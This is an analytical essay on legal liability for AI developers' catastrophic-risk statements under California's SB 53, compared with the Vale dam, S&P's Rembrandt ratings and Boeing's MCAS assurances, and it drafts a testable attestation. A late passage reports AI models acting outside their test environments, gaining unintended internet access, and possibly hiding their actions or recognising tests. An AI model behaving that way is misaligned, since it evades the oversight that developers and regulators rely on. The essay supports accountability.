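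Some laws give firmer protection to people who follow official advice. FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code* includes a provision that protects anyone who in good faith follows a written interpretive opinion from the relevant commissioner, or an opinion of the attorney general, even if a court later finds the opinion invalid. SB 53 has no equivalent, so a developer can't protect itself by getting the state to approve its wording in advance. A private law firm's letter is only evidence that the developer acted reasonably.

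A legally required audit would not settle the matter either, because a developer can fully comply with an inadequate framework. The FRONTIER Act would have outside auditors certify whether a developer followed its framework.

### When a developer has to correct or update a statement

Both state exceptions use the past tense, covering a statement that "was" reasonable. A court should therefore consider what the developer knew, or should have known, when it made the statement. Later discoveries don't make the original statement unreasonable, but they may create new obligations.

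Suppose an officer publishes a risk judgment in March that cites clean test results. In June, engineers find that a bug had recorded failures as passes. The statement about the results was false from the beginning, although nobody knew. Securities lawyers call the obligation to fix such an error a duty to correct. In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), the Seventh Circuit said the duty applies when a company makes a statement about the past that it believes at the time but later learns was untrue.

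Suppose that the March results were accurate, but in June outsiders discover a new way to get past the model's safeguards. Nothing in the March statement was wrong at the time. An obligation to revise it would be a duty to update, which courts are more reluctant to impose. In *Stransky*, the court refused to require companies to revise forecasts that later events had made wrong.

The Second Circuit went further in a 1993 case about Time Warner. The company had told the public that it was looking for partners to help reduce its large debts, but not that it was also considering a sale of new shares on terms that would hurt existing shareholders. The court held that a company that has publicized one plan may have to disclose an alternative it is actively considering. Similarly, a developer that has promised to keep a model behind strict safeguards might have to disclose that it is seriously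 considering removing them.

SB 53 has no general duty to correct or update a risk statement. Developers must publish a new report when they release a substantially modified model. They may amend a report of a critical safety incident when they learn more, but they don't have to. An outdated judgment about an unchanged model could therefore stay on a developer's website for months. The attorney general could argue that the developer makes the statement again every day it stays up, but a court might not agree. If an executive repeats the judgment in July, the June discovery clearly counts in assessing the July statement.

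The U.S. House bill deals with this more directly for the largest developers. An outside verifier must notify the Commerce Department and the developer within seven days if it determines that something the developer told the department after an earlier assessment is no longer accurate, or that its own earlier finding of acceptable risk no longer holds.

### Who has to prove reasonableness

SB 53 does not specify whether the developer must prove that its statement was reasonable or the state must prove that it was not. The RAISE Act and section 4(e) of the FRONTIER Act also leave this open. SB 53 does assign the burden of proof in retaliation suits. The employee must first show that whistleblowing probably contributed to the punishment, and the developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way regardless.

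Courts usually expect whoever claims an exception to prove that it applies. In *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), a laboratory had laid off 31 workers, 30 of them at least 40 years old. Federal law bans age discrimination but exempts decisions based on "reasonable factors other than age". The U.S. Supreme Court held that the employer had to prove its factors were reasonable, partly because Congress had written the exemption separately from the ban. SB 53 has the same structure, and the developer has most of the evidence about its own inquiry.

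A developer could respond by citing the committee's September analysis. In one place, the committee described the clause as "exempting" certain statements, which suggests that the developer must prove the exemption as a defense. In another, it wrote that a materially false or misleading statement "does not include" one that was reasonable and made in good faith. On that reading, the state would have to prove unreasonableness as part of the violation. The two securities rules closest to SB 53's clause also conflict, since section 11 requires directors to prove their reasonable investigation, while Rule 175 requires the challenger to disprove a reasonable basis.

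The developer will probably have to prove that the exception applies, but the issue is unsettled. The burden of proof matters most when records are sparse, because if nobody can establish why a company dismissed an evaluator's warning, whoever has the burden loses. Placing the burden on developers would also encourage them to write down their reasons.

### Whether the exception leaves anything to enforce

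Critics could argue that the exception makes the ban nearly useless. Developers write their own risk thresholds and choose their own experts, and few outsiders know enough to contradict them. If any judgment that a respectable expert supports counts as reasonable, the ban applies only to developers who lie, and fraud and consumer protection laws already cover many of them.

A developer does not get to decide what is reasonable. A court can hear from independent experts and compare the company's inquiry with what a careful developer would have done, even if no actual developer did it. In the 1932 case of the *T.J. Hooper*, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tugs didn't carry them. Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible anyway, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting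 new devices. Similarly, rushed biological testing would not become reasonable just because every AI company did it.

This reply is right about the law, but someone still has to find out that the inquiry was careless, and the changes that introduced the exception made that harder. According to the committee's September analysis, legislators also dropped annual independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The outside testers best placed to notice a careless assessment therefore have no protection under SB 53 if they report it.

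Others have the opposite worry, that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. One reader argued this in a discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong. SB 53 does require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. But interviews and blog posts are voluntary, and a nervous legal department could stop an executive from giving a frank warning as easily as a false reassurance. Without the exception, even a careful executive would risk a penalty for an honest mistake, and companies would have still more reason to say nothing.

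## How certified safety judgments fared after disasters and losses

No court has yet ruled on a certificate about catastrophic AI risk, but people have given similar assurances about dams, bonds and airliners. Judges and regulators examined some of those assurances after the unlikely disaster or loss happened. In each of the three cases below, someone gave a confident assurance while the organization's own files contained evidence against it.

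### The dam with a stability certificate

Dam I, at an iron ore mine near the Brazilian town of Brumadinho, held back tailings, the wet, fine-grained waste from processing ore. It belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest iron ore producers. On January 25, 2019, the dam collapsed and the mud killed 270 people.

Brazilian rules required mine owners to send the regulator a stability declaration for each large tailings dam twice a year. The engineer who signed it attested that he had reviewed the dam's safety and that the dam was stable. Engineers from the Brazilian arm of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, signed declarations for Dam I in June and September 2018.

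The declaration was based on a factor of safety, the dam's strength divided by the forces pushing it to fail, and gave no probability of collapse. At 1.0, the dam is on the verge of collapse. The right minimum depends on how the tailings are assumed to behave. If water can drain out of them as the load changes, they keep most of their strength, and the usual minimum in Brazil was 1.5. If the water is trapped, loose tailings can suddenly lose their strength and flow like a liquid. An expert panel that Vale convened in 2017 recommended a minimum of 1.3 for this "undrained" case.

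TÜV SÜD calculated an undrained safety factor of 1.09, and another engineering firm, Potamos, had calculated 1.06 the year before. TÜV SÜD still passed the dam, using a minimum of 1.05 taken from academic research. After the collapse, Vale said that the dam's safety factor had been above the Brazilian standard. That was fair for the drained case, but investigators hired by Vale's lawyers concluded that the tailings had liquefied, a danger assessed by the undrained calculation. Brazil's mining regulator then made 1.3 a legal requirement.

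The engineers had doubts before they signed. In May 2018, Makoto Namba of TÜV SÜD told colleagues by email that the dam would probably not pass and that, strictly speaking, they could not sign. He expected Vale to pressure them and ask whether they would sign anyway. Namba signed, and later told police he had felt pressure from a Vale manager and feared losing the contract. In September 2018, another firm, Tractebel, refused to certify the dam, and Vale gave the job to TÜV SÜD.

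Reuters reported in February 2019 that Vale's internal limit was a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure per year, and that a company document from October 2018 put Dam I's chance at 1 in 5,000, twice the limit. Vale replied that it knew of no report mentioning an imminent risk of collapse. That did not address the estimate, because a dam can be far over the limit without being about to collapse. A dam with a 1 in 5,000 chance of failing each year has a 99.8% chance of surviving a decade.

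In April 2022, the SEC (2022) charged Vale with misleading investors about the dam's safety, alleging that since 2016 it had manipulated safety audits and obtained fraudulent stability certificates. Vale's shares trade in New York, so the American case concerned what investors were told and the more than $4 billion they lost. According to an extract from the complaint in an NYU database, the SEC accused Vale of knowingly using unreliable laboratory data to get the stability declarations and concealing material information from its auditors.

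One disputed statement was that all of Vale's dams had been certified as stable. That was literally true of Dam I, because the certificate existed. But if the SEC was right about how Vale obtained the certificate, the statement was a half-truth under the omission test, because investors would assume that an auditor with good data had reached the conclusion freely. Vale had also told investors that it followed the "strictest international practices", which is hard to reconcile with a safety factor of 1.09.

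Vale settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and no court decided whether any of this was fraud. The SEC (2023) announced that Vale had agreed to pay a $25 million penalty plus $30.9 million in disgorged gains and interest. A judge entered the agreed judgment in April 2023. Brazilian prosecutors had separately charged 16 employees of Vale and TÜV SÜD with homicide in 2020.

### The AAA rating on the Rembrandt notes

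The second case did go to trial, and the judge examined the numbers in detail. In 2006, the Dutch bank ABN Amro created an investment that it sold in Australia as the "Rembrandt" notes. The ratings agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) gave them its highest rating, AAA. An intermediary called Local Government Financial Services (LGFS) bought most of the notes at issue and sold about A$16 million of them to 13 town and regional councils in New South Wales. The councils got back less than 10% of their money when the notes failed in October 2008.

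Investors in the notes were, in effect, selling insurance against default by the companies in two market indexes, covering up to 15 times the amount they had invested. If the notes lost money, the formula increased the bet, up to that cap. ABN Amro itself compared this to a gambler who doubles his stake after each loss. The notes would either earn enough to pay everyone back within ten years or fall below 10% of their original value and shut down.

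On S&P's scale, AAA meant that the notes' capacity to meet their obligations was "extremely strong". To earn that rating, the notes also had to default in fewer than 0.728% of simulated futures, or 728 runs out of 100,000, according to the trial judge, Jagot (2012), in *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd*. Spread evenly over ten years, that limit is about a 1 in 1,400 chance each year.

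With 100,000 runs, chance would normally move the result by only about 0.05 percentage points either way. But every run starts from the same assumptions, so a very precise result can still be badly wrong. The most important assumptions here were about the spread, which is the yearly price of the insurance, measured in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Investors earned the spread, so low spreads were bad for the notes.

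| Input | What S&P assumed | What the evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility of the spread | 15% | About 28% on average since the indexes began |
| Long-run spread | 40 basis points for one year, then 80 for nine | No rational reason to stop at one year; with two years at 40, the notes failed the AAA test |
| Starting spread | 36 basis points | 29.4 on the day S&P rated the councils' notes |
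| Cost of companies in the indexes being downgraded | None | A real potential cost, which other agencies allowed for |

The 15% figure came from ABN Amro, which told S&P in writing five times that this was the historical average. S&P had begun with 35%, the figure it used for another product based on the same indexes, but the notes could not get a AAA rating at 35% under the bank's other assumptions. S&P believed the bank and never calculated the average itself, although Jagot found that it could easily have done so.

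S&P's first AAA rating for this type of investment therefore rested partly on an honest mistake about volatility. The rating it gave on October 31, 2006, to the notes that LGFS would sell to the councils was much harder to defend. By then S&P had decided that volatility should be 25%, and it knew that spreads had fallen far enough to threaten the rating. But ABN Amro described the new notes as a copy of an earlier issue, and S&P gave them AAA without modeling them. Correcting either the volatility or the spreads alone would have ruled out that rating. A senior analyst who had worked on the rating wrote that he knew how the ratings had come about and that they "had nothing to do with the model".

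Jagot held that by rating the notes AAA, S&P claimed both that it thought them extremely safe and that it had reached that opinion on reasonable grounds and with reasonable care. She found that both claims were false and that S&P knew it, which made the rating misleading under Australian statutes. She also found S&P negligent, because it owed investors a duty of reasonable care and had used methods that no reasonably competent agency could have used.

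S&P argued on appeal that Jagot's decision would "turn predictions about the future into guarantees", according to Clarke and Edwards (2014) in *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal*. Jagot had already answered a version of this argument. In a passage Varma quotes in *On rating Rembrandts*, she wrote that the notes' performance determined whether investors had a loss to sue over, but could not show whether S&P had been careless, which depended on what S&P did when it assigned the rating. She said the issue was "whether any reasonable ratings agency could have so conducted itself", and denied that she was choosing between respectable methods.

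Three appeal judges unanimously upheld the trial judge's main findings in June 2014, in *ABN AMRO Bank NV v Bathurst Regional Council*. Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014) reports that S&P had by then accepted that the rating was flawed, and that the judges called it "unreasonable, unjustified and misleading". The Federal Court of Australia's *Summary of Decisions of Interest* (2015) describes the trial decision as probably the first judgment against a ratings agency for negligence and misleading conduct.

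Jagot's orders gave the councils about A$15.8 million and LGFS about A$16 million, according to Mondaq's *Full Federal Court upholds landmark judgment*. She held S&P, ABN Amro and LGFS each responsible for a third of the councils' losses. The appeal judges read the rule on sharing liability more narrowly, and InvestorDaily's *Federal Court rejects S&P appeal* (2014) reported that each of the three was 100 percent liable.

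This test is close to the Eleventh Circuit's test in the hospice case *AseraCare*, where a sincere prognosis was false if no reasonable doctor could have reached it. The Australian case shows that a challenger can meet that standard even when the judgment is a forecast and the model behind it is, as a witness put it, "grotesquely complicated". It helped that the errors were simple, such as a mismatch between 15% and 28% that could be seen without a theory of credit markets.

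The duty of care may not extend as easily to AI safety judgments. The appeal judges stressed that the councils could not check the rating themselves. Clarke and Edwards doubt that an English court would be as sympathetic to investors who made no attempt to assess the risk of default. A regulator that can demand a developer's test results can check more than the councils could, but members of the public, who see only a published summary, are in much the same position as the councils.

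Varma objects to rating the notes at all. AAA corporate bonds rarely default in their first few years, while the Rembrandt notes were riskiest at the start, when their borrowing was highest. A default on the notes would also cost investors 90% of their money, much more than a default on a AAA corporate bond usually would. Even an accurate probability of default would therefore have made the notes look more like ordinary AAA bonds than they were.

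### Boeing's assurance between two crashes

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Indonesian investigators published a preliminary report a month later, and Boeing responded in a November 27 press release, assuring passengers that the MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". On March 10, 2019, MCAS contributed to the crash of a second MAX in Ethiopia, which killed 157 people.

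Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize an unwanted activation of MCAS and correct it within seconds. It therefore classified the failure as less than catastrophic and did not apply aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Investigators for the U.S. House of Representatives later found that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had described the result as catastrophic.

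After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that, without a fix, MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, even if 99 out of 100 crews handled the failure correctly. That is roughly one every three years if the fleet flies for 45 years. Because the analysis is dated December 3, six days after the press release, it can't establish what Boeing knew when it gave the assurance, but it shows how bad the risk looked on the evidence available at about that time.

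The SEC relied instead on Boeing's internal safety review. In September 2022 orders, it found that Boeing had already concluded that MCAS posed an ongoing "airplane safety issue" and had begun redesigning it. Boeing's press release, which chief executive Dennis Muilenburg had edited and approved, mentioned neither fact but highlighted parts of the Indonesian report that pointed to pilot error and poor maintenance. The SEC also faulted Muilenburg for telling investors after the second crash that nothing had slipped through the certification process, when he knew of information that called this into question.

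Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million. Neither admitted nor denied the findings, which were the SEC's, not a court's. The SEC charged them with negligence, so it did not have to prove that either had disbelieved the assurance. Muilenburg may well have thought the MAX was safe to fly while engineers worked on the software, but the assurance still left out facts.

Investors also brought a class action over Boeing's statements about the MAX. In August 2022, a federal judge in Chicago let part of it proceed. As in the ruling on Cruise's robotaxis, the judge tested the investors' allegations and made no finding about what Boeing's executives knew.

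Whether the November assurance was an opinion is debatable. "Safe" is an evaluation, and Boeing could say that everyone understands it as the manufacturer's own view. But the sentence did not include "we believe", and it compared the MAX with other aircraft whose accident records are public. A plane with an unresolved safety problem is hard to rank alongside the safest airliners ever built. Even if a court called the whole sentence an opinion, Boeing would still be responsible under *Omnicare* for leaving out facts that conflicted with the opinion's apparent basis.

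In a related criminal case, Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, which led the agency to leave the software out of its pilot training report. Prosecutors tried only one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. Boeing had therefore admitted something that prosecutors could not prove against him beyond a reasonable doubt. A judge dismissed the charge against Boeing in November 2025 at the government's request.

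### What liability turned on

| Case | Assurance | Measure behind it | Main ground of liability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vale | The dam is stable | Factor of safety of 1.09, against a recommended 1.3 | Certificates allegedly obtained with bad data and by misleading auditors | Settlement without admission |
| Rembrandt notes | Capacity to pay is "extremely strong" | Default in under 0.728% of simulations | A method no competent agency would use, and knowledge that the opinion lacked reasonable grounds | Court findings, upheld on appeal |
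| Boeing | As safe as any airplane ever flown | One catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | Omission of Boeing's own finding of a safety issue | SEC settlements without admission |

Only in the Rembrandt case did a court decide when a judgment about an uncertain future is wrong. The settlements are weaker authority, since a company may pay $200 million because it expects to lose or because a long public fight over two crashes would cost more. They still show which evidence the SEC thought it could use. The SEC did not argue in either case that the assurance must have been false because people died.

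The councils could claim negligence only because they had suffered a loss, and police read Namba's emails only because of the collapse, so the three cases are an unrepresentative sample. Other dams with a safety factor of 1.09 may still be standing, with certificates that nobody has examined. If regulators investigate a judgment only after a catastrophe, they will usually miss a careless signer, because the catastrophe was unlikely even on a realistic estimate.

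Evidence that people disbelieved their own statements was helpful but not always necessary. Namba's email is a very clear record of private doubt, and S&P's analysts were just as blunt. But S&P would have been negligent even if everyone there had sincerely believed the 15% figure, and the SEC did not need to show that Muilenburg was lying.

Challenges to these judgments relied mostly on measurable facts. Anyone could compare 1.09 with 1.3, or recalculate the volatility of an index. Those comparisons turned a dispute about whether something was "stable" or "extremely strong" into one about a number and the reasons for departing from it.

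### Why an AI certification would be harder to test

AI has no equivalent of the minimum safety factor of 1.3. Nobody can divide the strength of a model's safeguards by the force of the attacks on them and compare the result with an accepted professional minimum. Each developer sets its own thresholds instead. When TÜV SÜD used 1.05, other engineers could say that it was too low and cite a recommendation that Vale itself had commissioned. If an AI developer loosens its threshold before a release, the clearest comparison may be with the developer's own previous threshold.

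The other fields also have long records of failure. S&P could tie AAA to a default rate because companies have defaulted on bonds for more than a century. The geotechnical engineer Michael Davies estimated in 2002 that two to five of the world's roughly 3,500 tailings dams had a major failure each year, or between 1 in 1,750 and 1 in 700 per dam. The count of dams was rough, but it's enough to raise a question about Vale's internal figure of 1 in 5,000. That figure would have made Dam I three to seven times safer than average, even though the dam fell well short of the recommended margin. Nobody can do the same check on a developer's estimate that its model poses an annual risk of 1 in 5,000, because no comparable group of models has failed often enough to give an average.

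Agreed measures do not guarantee safety. All three fields had them, and in all three the problems came from the assumptions. S&P used a strict threshold of 0.728% but put the wrong volatility into its model. Aviation's limit of one in a billion did not protect against the MCAS failure because Boeing had assumed that pilots would catch it in time. An AI industry that agreed on a maximum probability of catastrophe would have the same weakness, and probably a worse one, because it would have less data to check its assumptions against.

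Some of the failures in these cases would be just as easy to prove against an AI developer, and proving them would not require knowing the true probability of a catastrophe. S&P used old modeling to rate new notes because the bank, ABN Amro, called them a copy. A developer could similarly certify an updated model using its predecessor's test results, and the dates on the files would show it. ABN Amro also knew roughly how S&P would model the notes and found inputs that produced a AAA rating, much as a developer can train its model on an evaluator's questions. If a developer replaced an evaluator who refused to sign, as Vale did with Tractebel, the contracts and emails would show that too.

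The lack of an agreed measure also hurts honest signers. A dam engineer who calculates a safety factor of 1.4 with good data, and whose dam then fails, can show that she met the standard of her profession. An equally careful AI officer has no such number, so after a catastrophe she would have to persuade a court that her company's own threshold was sensible.

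## Testing and drafting an AI safety attestation

Leading AI developers already publish conclusions much like the specimen sentence, "In our judgment, this model poses no unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm." These conclusions mostly describe the risk in words rather than numbers, so it is hard to know what would prove them wrong.

### How developers word their conclusions

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of a model released in September, Anthropic wrote that its safeguards make the catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons "low, but still not negligible". It rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, as "low rather than very low". Anthropic said it changed this rating because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

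Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains the full argument. For misalignment, the argument consists of eight main claims, which Anthropic graded with phrases such as "very unlikely", "low" and "somewhat likely". Anthropic also listed ways it could be wrong. For example, its models might be better at hiding their actions than it believes, or more often realize that they are being tested.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic defined the risk as the expected catastrophic harm that nobody prevents. It divided this into the probability of each kind of misalignment, the harm that would follow, and the share of that harm its safeguards would miss. These could be multiplied if they were numbers, but Anthropic graded its claims in words, which made an inconsistency less obvious than percentages would have. It said the claims supported a rating of "very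 low" but that it had chosen "low" out of caution. Mowshowitz points out that one of the eight claims already put the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment at "low", so the total could not have been lower.

Readers also can't tell how far apart "low" and "very low" are. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected an earlier system card because it had written "low" in the summary and "very low" in the detailed analysis. Nobody who read only the summary could have spotted the mistake. Anthropic had rated the risk for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, as "Very low but not negligible". In another assessment, it rated the risk as very low but higher than for previous models, which gives the direction of the change but not its size.

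Anthropic uses a number for one risk, that AI will dangerously accelerate research. In the September system card, it concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed its threshold because AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's own AI progress, and because the model could not come close to replacing its researchers. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3 times. Mowshowitz disputed Anthropic's decision that its next model was still below the threshold, and the number gave him and other outsiders something specific to argue about. On biological weapons, he could only ask what test score would have triggered the next threshold. He calls such ratings "a function of vibes", although he thinks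 they usually lead to good decisions.

OpenAI states whether its safeguards are sufficient instead of rating the remaining risk. GPT-6 Astra was the first model it placed at its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and it delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen protections. OpenAI then wrote that it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", nearly the same words it had used about GPT-5.3-Codex. The wording comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in which the company promises not to deploy very capable models until it has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" those risks. The conclusion therefore repeats the standard without specifying how much risk is left. The April 2025 framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model could meet OpenAI's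 standard and still pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53, whose threshold is much lower.

OpenAI's *Safety Overview* for Astra calls the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders could test that claim, but a model can be safer than its predecessor and still be too dangerous to release. Google DeepMind's framework is built around "critical capability levels", the points at which a model's abilities could cause severe harm without safeguards. A finding that a model has not reached one describes the model's abilities and does not give a probability of catastrophe.

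### An invented case

The following case is invented. A large developer's risk team estimates that a new model has a 0.1% chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe, as SB 53 defines the term. The team's range is 0.01% to 2%. An outside evaluator puts the chance at 1%. The developer planned five tests before release but finished only four. The fifth would have shown whether attackers could remove the model's safeguards by retraining it. The officer knows all this, thinks the risk is acceptable, and signs the specimen sentence without caveats.

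To compare the laws, suppose she signs the sentence under penalty of perjury in a document the law requires her to swear to. No such requirement exists today. The company also publishes the sentence in its SB 53 report and repeats it in the offering document for its shares. When the omitted facts come out, the share price falls. Section 11 and the securities fraud rules protect investors, so they would not apply to a confidential filing that only a regulator sees.

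The sentence states an opinion the officer holds, so she has not committed perjury. Under *Omnicare*, she has not made an untrue statement of fact either.

A challenger would also have difficulty showing that her judgment was objectively wrong. The evaluator gave a higher number but did not call the risk unreasonable, and the company has no numerical limit to compare it with. Under *AseraCare*, the challenger would have to show that no reasonable expert could have agreed with her. Under the Third Circuit's approach in *Care Alternatives*, one credible expert who called the risk unreasonable might be enough to get the question to a jury.

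Her omissions are a bigger problem for her. A regulator who read only her sentence would assume that the company had finished its main safety tests and that any outside evaluator broadly agreed. In fact, the evaluator's estimate was ten times the team's, and the unfinished test concerned the safeguards that the team's low estimate depended on.

SB 53's good-faith exception probably would not protect the company. The officer was honest, but she knew about both problems and could have disclosed them in two sentences, so leaving them out seems unreasonable. The company would have a better argument if it had decided not to let customers retrain the model and had kept its own copy secure, because the unfinished test would then matter much less.

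### Changing one fact at a time

The table gives the likely result if one fact in the invented case changes. No court has decided a case like this, so each prediction has a confidence level in parentheses.

| What changes | Perjury | SB 53 | Section 11 | Securities fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No, because she believed it (high) | Probably a violation, because the omissions mislead and were not reasonable (medium) | Company probably liable, because intent is irrelevant (medium) | Uncertain, because she knew the facts but may not have realized that leaving them out would mislead (low) |
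| She privately puts the risk at 5% | Probably, if she thinks 5% is unreasonable (medium) | Violation, because she can hardly claim good faith (high) | Company probably liable for the same omissions (medium) | Probably liable, because she knew investors had a false picture (medium) |
| She never saw the outside estimate | No (high) | Probably a violation, because she still left out the unfinished test (medium) | Company probably liable, because her ignorance is no defense for it (medium) | Probably not, unless she avoided looking (medium) |
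| The company discloses the outside estimate and the team's range | No (high) | Uncertain, because the unfinished test is still missing (low) | Uncertain, for the same reason (low) | Probably not, because it disclosed the worst numbers (medium) |
| She adds "we completed all planned tests" | Yes, because she knows this is untrue (high) | Violation, because it is a false fact (high) | Company liable if the test mattered to investors (high) | Probably liable, because she knew it was false (medium) |
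| A catastrophe follows an honest and careful judgment | No (high) | Probably no violation (medium) | Probably not liable (medium) | No, because there is no scienter (high) |

An officer who privately puts the risk at 5% has not necessarily lied, because she swore only that the risk was not unreasonable. She might sincerely think that a 5% chance is worth taking. A jury might not believe her, since 5% is more than twice the top of her own team's range. It is also unclear whether swearing to a statement she didn't believe is enough for perjury if the model turns out to be safe.

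The false claim about the tests would be the easiest to prove, because the test records would show that the fifth test was unfinished and nobody would need to decide how dangerous the model was. She would still have a defense to perjury if a manager had told her the test was done and she had believed him.

For the last row, suppose that the company had also finished the fifth test and disclosed both estimates, so that the catastrophe is the only evidence against the officer. Nobody had that evidence when she signed. Victims could still sue the company over the harm, but they would have to show that releasing the model was careless, whether or not the statement was false.

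### Putting numbers on "unreasonable"

The specimen sentence includes neither a probability nor an amount of harm. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss, the average yearly cost of the risk over many similar cases. The table uses harms of $1 billion, about SB 53's threshold for catastrophic property damage, and $1 trillion.

| Annual probability | Expected loss if the harm is $1 billion | Expected loss if the harm is $1 trillion |
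|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $100,000 | $100 million |
| 0.1% | $1 million | $1 billion |
| 2% | $20 million | $20 billion |

The largest expected loss is 200,000 times the smallest, yet the officer could have had any of the six in mind when she signed.

The differences affect what a careful company should do. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and would halve the risk. If a catastrophe would cost $1 billion, the safeguard is worth buying at a 2% risk, because it avoids $10 million of expected loss a year, but not at 0.1%, where it avoids only $500,000. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the safeguard is worth buying even at 0.01%. So under the negligence test, whether skipping it is reasonable can depend on numbers that the sentence leaves out.

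The team's headline estimate of 0.1% can also be misleading. Suppose the team thinks there is a one in two chance that the right figure is about 0.1%, a one in four chance that it is about 0.01%, and a one in four chance that it is about 2%. The average is 0.55%, more than five times the headline estimate, because the 2% case raises the average much more than the 0.01% case lowers it. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss is about $5.5 billion a year, not $1 billion.

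The result also depends on whose losses count. A company worth $300 billion cannot lose more than that, so if it considers only its own losses, it will ignore more than two-thirds of a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

### A version that someone could test

The officer in the invented case could sign a longer statement instead:

> As of December 1, 2026, we judge that this model, with the safeguards listed in Annex A, meets our standard for release, which is an average estimated chance of less than 1% a year that the model will contribute to a catastrophe as SB 53 defines one. Our risk team's best estimate is 0.1% a year, with a range from 0.01% to 2% and an average of 0.55% across that range. An outside evaluator estimates 1%, which would not meet our standard. We think this is too high because the evaluator did not consider our account monitoring. Averaging our 0.55% with the evaluator's 1%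 gives about 0.8%. We finished four of our five planned tests. We do not know whether attackers could remove the safeguards by retraining the model, so we do not let customers retrain it. We will revise this statement before we allow retraining, and we will revise or withdraw it within seven days if our average estimate reaches 1% or if we learn that a listed safeguard has failed. It expires on June 1, 2027.

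An investigator could check most of this against the company's records, including whether the company finished four tests, whether it had blocked retraining, what the evaluator considered, and when the team chose its weights. The statement also shows how much the conclusion depends on the standard. With a limit of 0.5%, the officer could not sign, even though her team's best estimate is only 0.1%.

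The probabilities are harder to check. A company could adjust the weights in its average until the result fell below the limit, much as ABN Amro found inputs that earned the Rembrandt notes a AAA rating. The result would be more convincing if the team set the weights before seeing the final test results.

A regulator might reasonably object that a 1% annual chance of catastrophe is far too high. Nothing in the specimen sentence would have prompted that objection.

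The statement should also be precise about what a dissenter disputes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion," which is different from estimating that the risk is high. Writing only "METR disagreed with our rating" would leave readers unsure whether METR objected to the rating itself or to the evidence for it.

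The expiry date matters because these judgments go out of date quickly. In February, Anthropic said it expected to publish a risk report every three to six months, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a section on the timing of these reports. But a safeguard can fail between reports. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August that the filters had been off for eleven months on those chats. In the same report, it downgraded a safety verdict it had given itself in February. Under the longer statement, the company would have to revise its judgment within a week of learning about such a failure.

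Readers also need to know what has changed. OpenAI (2026) included a dated list of updates in its system card for Astra. A court could use a list like that to work out what the company was telling people on a particular day.

### What the longer version costs

A company that discloses more gives its critics more to use. Anthropic told members of Congress about incidents in which its models had acted outside their test environments. The Office of Rep. Casar published a follow-up letter that used dates Anthropic had supplied and called the company's answer "troubling on its own terms". The earliest incident was in April and went undetected for about three months, and Anthropic began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. From those dates, the office fairly concluded that Anthropic's own systems might never have caught the incidents. Nobody outside the company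 could have reached that conclusion if Anthropic had published only a one-word rating.

But candor can also earn some trust. Mowshowitz criticized Anthropic over the same failure, noting that a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation before anyone noticed. His opinion of the company still improved somewhat because it had disclosed problems voluntarily, though he assumed it had not left out the worst of them. A developer that publishes less than its competitors may avoid this scrutiny, which is a good reason for the law to require the same information from all of them.

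Detailed disclosure can also help attackers. Anyone who reads that the retraining test is unfinished knows which weakness to look for. The risk is tolerable in the invented case because customers can't retrain the model. If they could, the details would belong in a confidential annex.

Readers would then need to know whether the missing details affect the conclusion. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had not redacted any additional information important to its conclusions. An attestation could include a similar statement from someone who had seen everything.

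That person must also be free to disagree in public. In October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. But if a company with that right vetoed a hostile review, the public might never learn it existed.

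The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, has a partial solution. If a developer redacted an outside verifier's report, the public version would have to describe what kind of information is missing and why. The developer and the verifier would have to keep the full report for at least five years. If federal or participating state officials thought a redaction was too broad, they could ask the Commerce Department to review it within 30 days.

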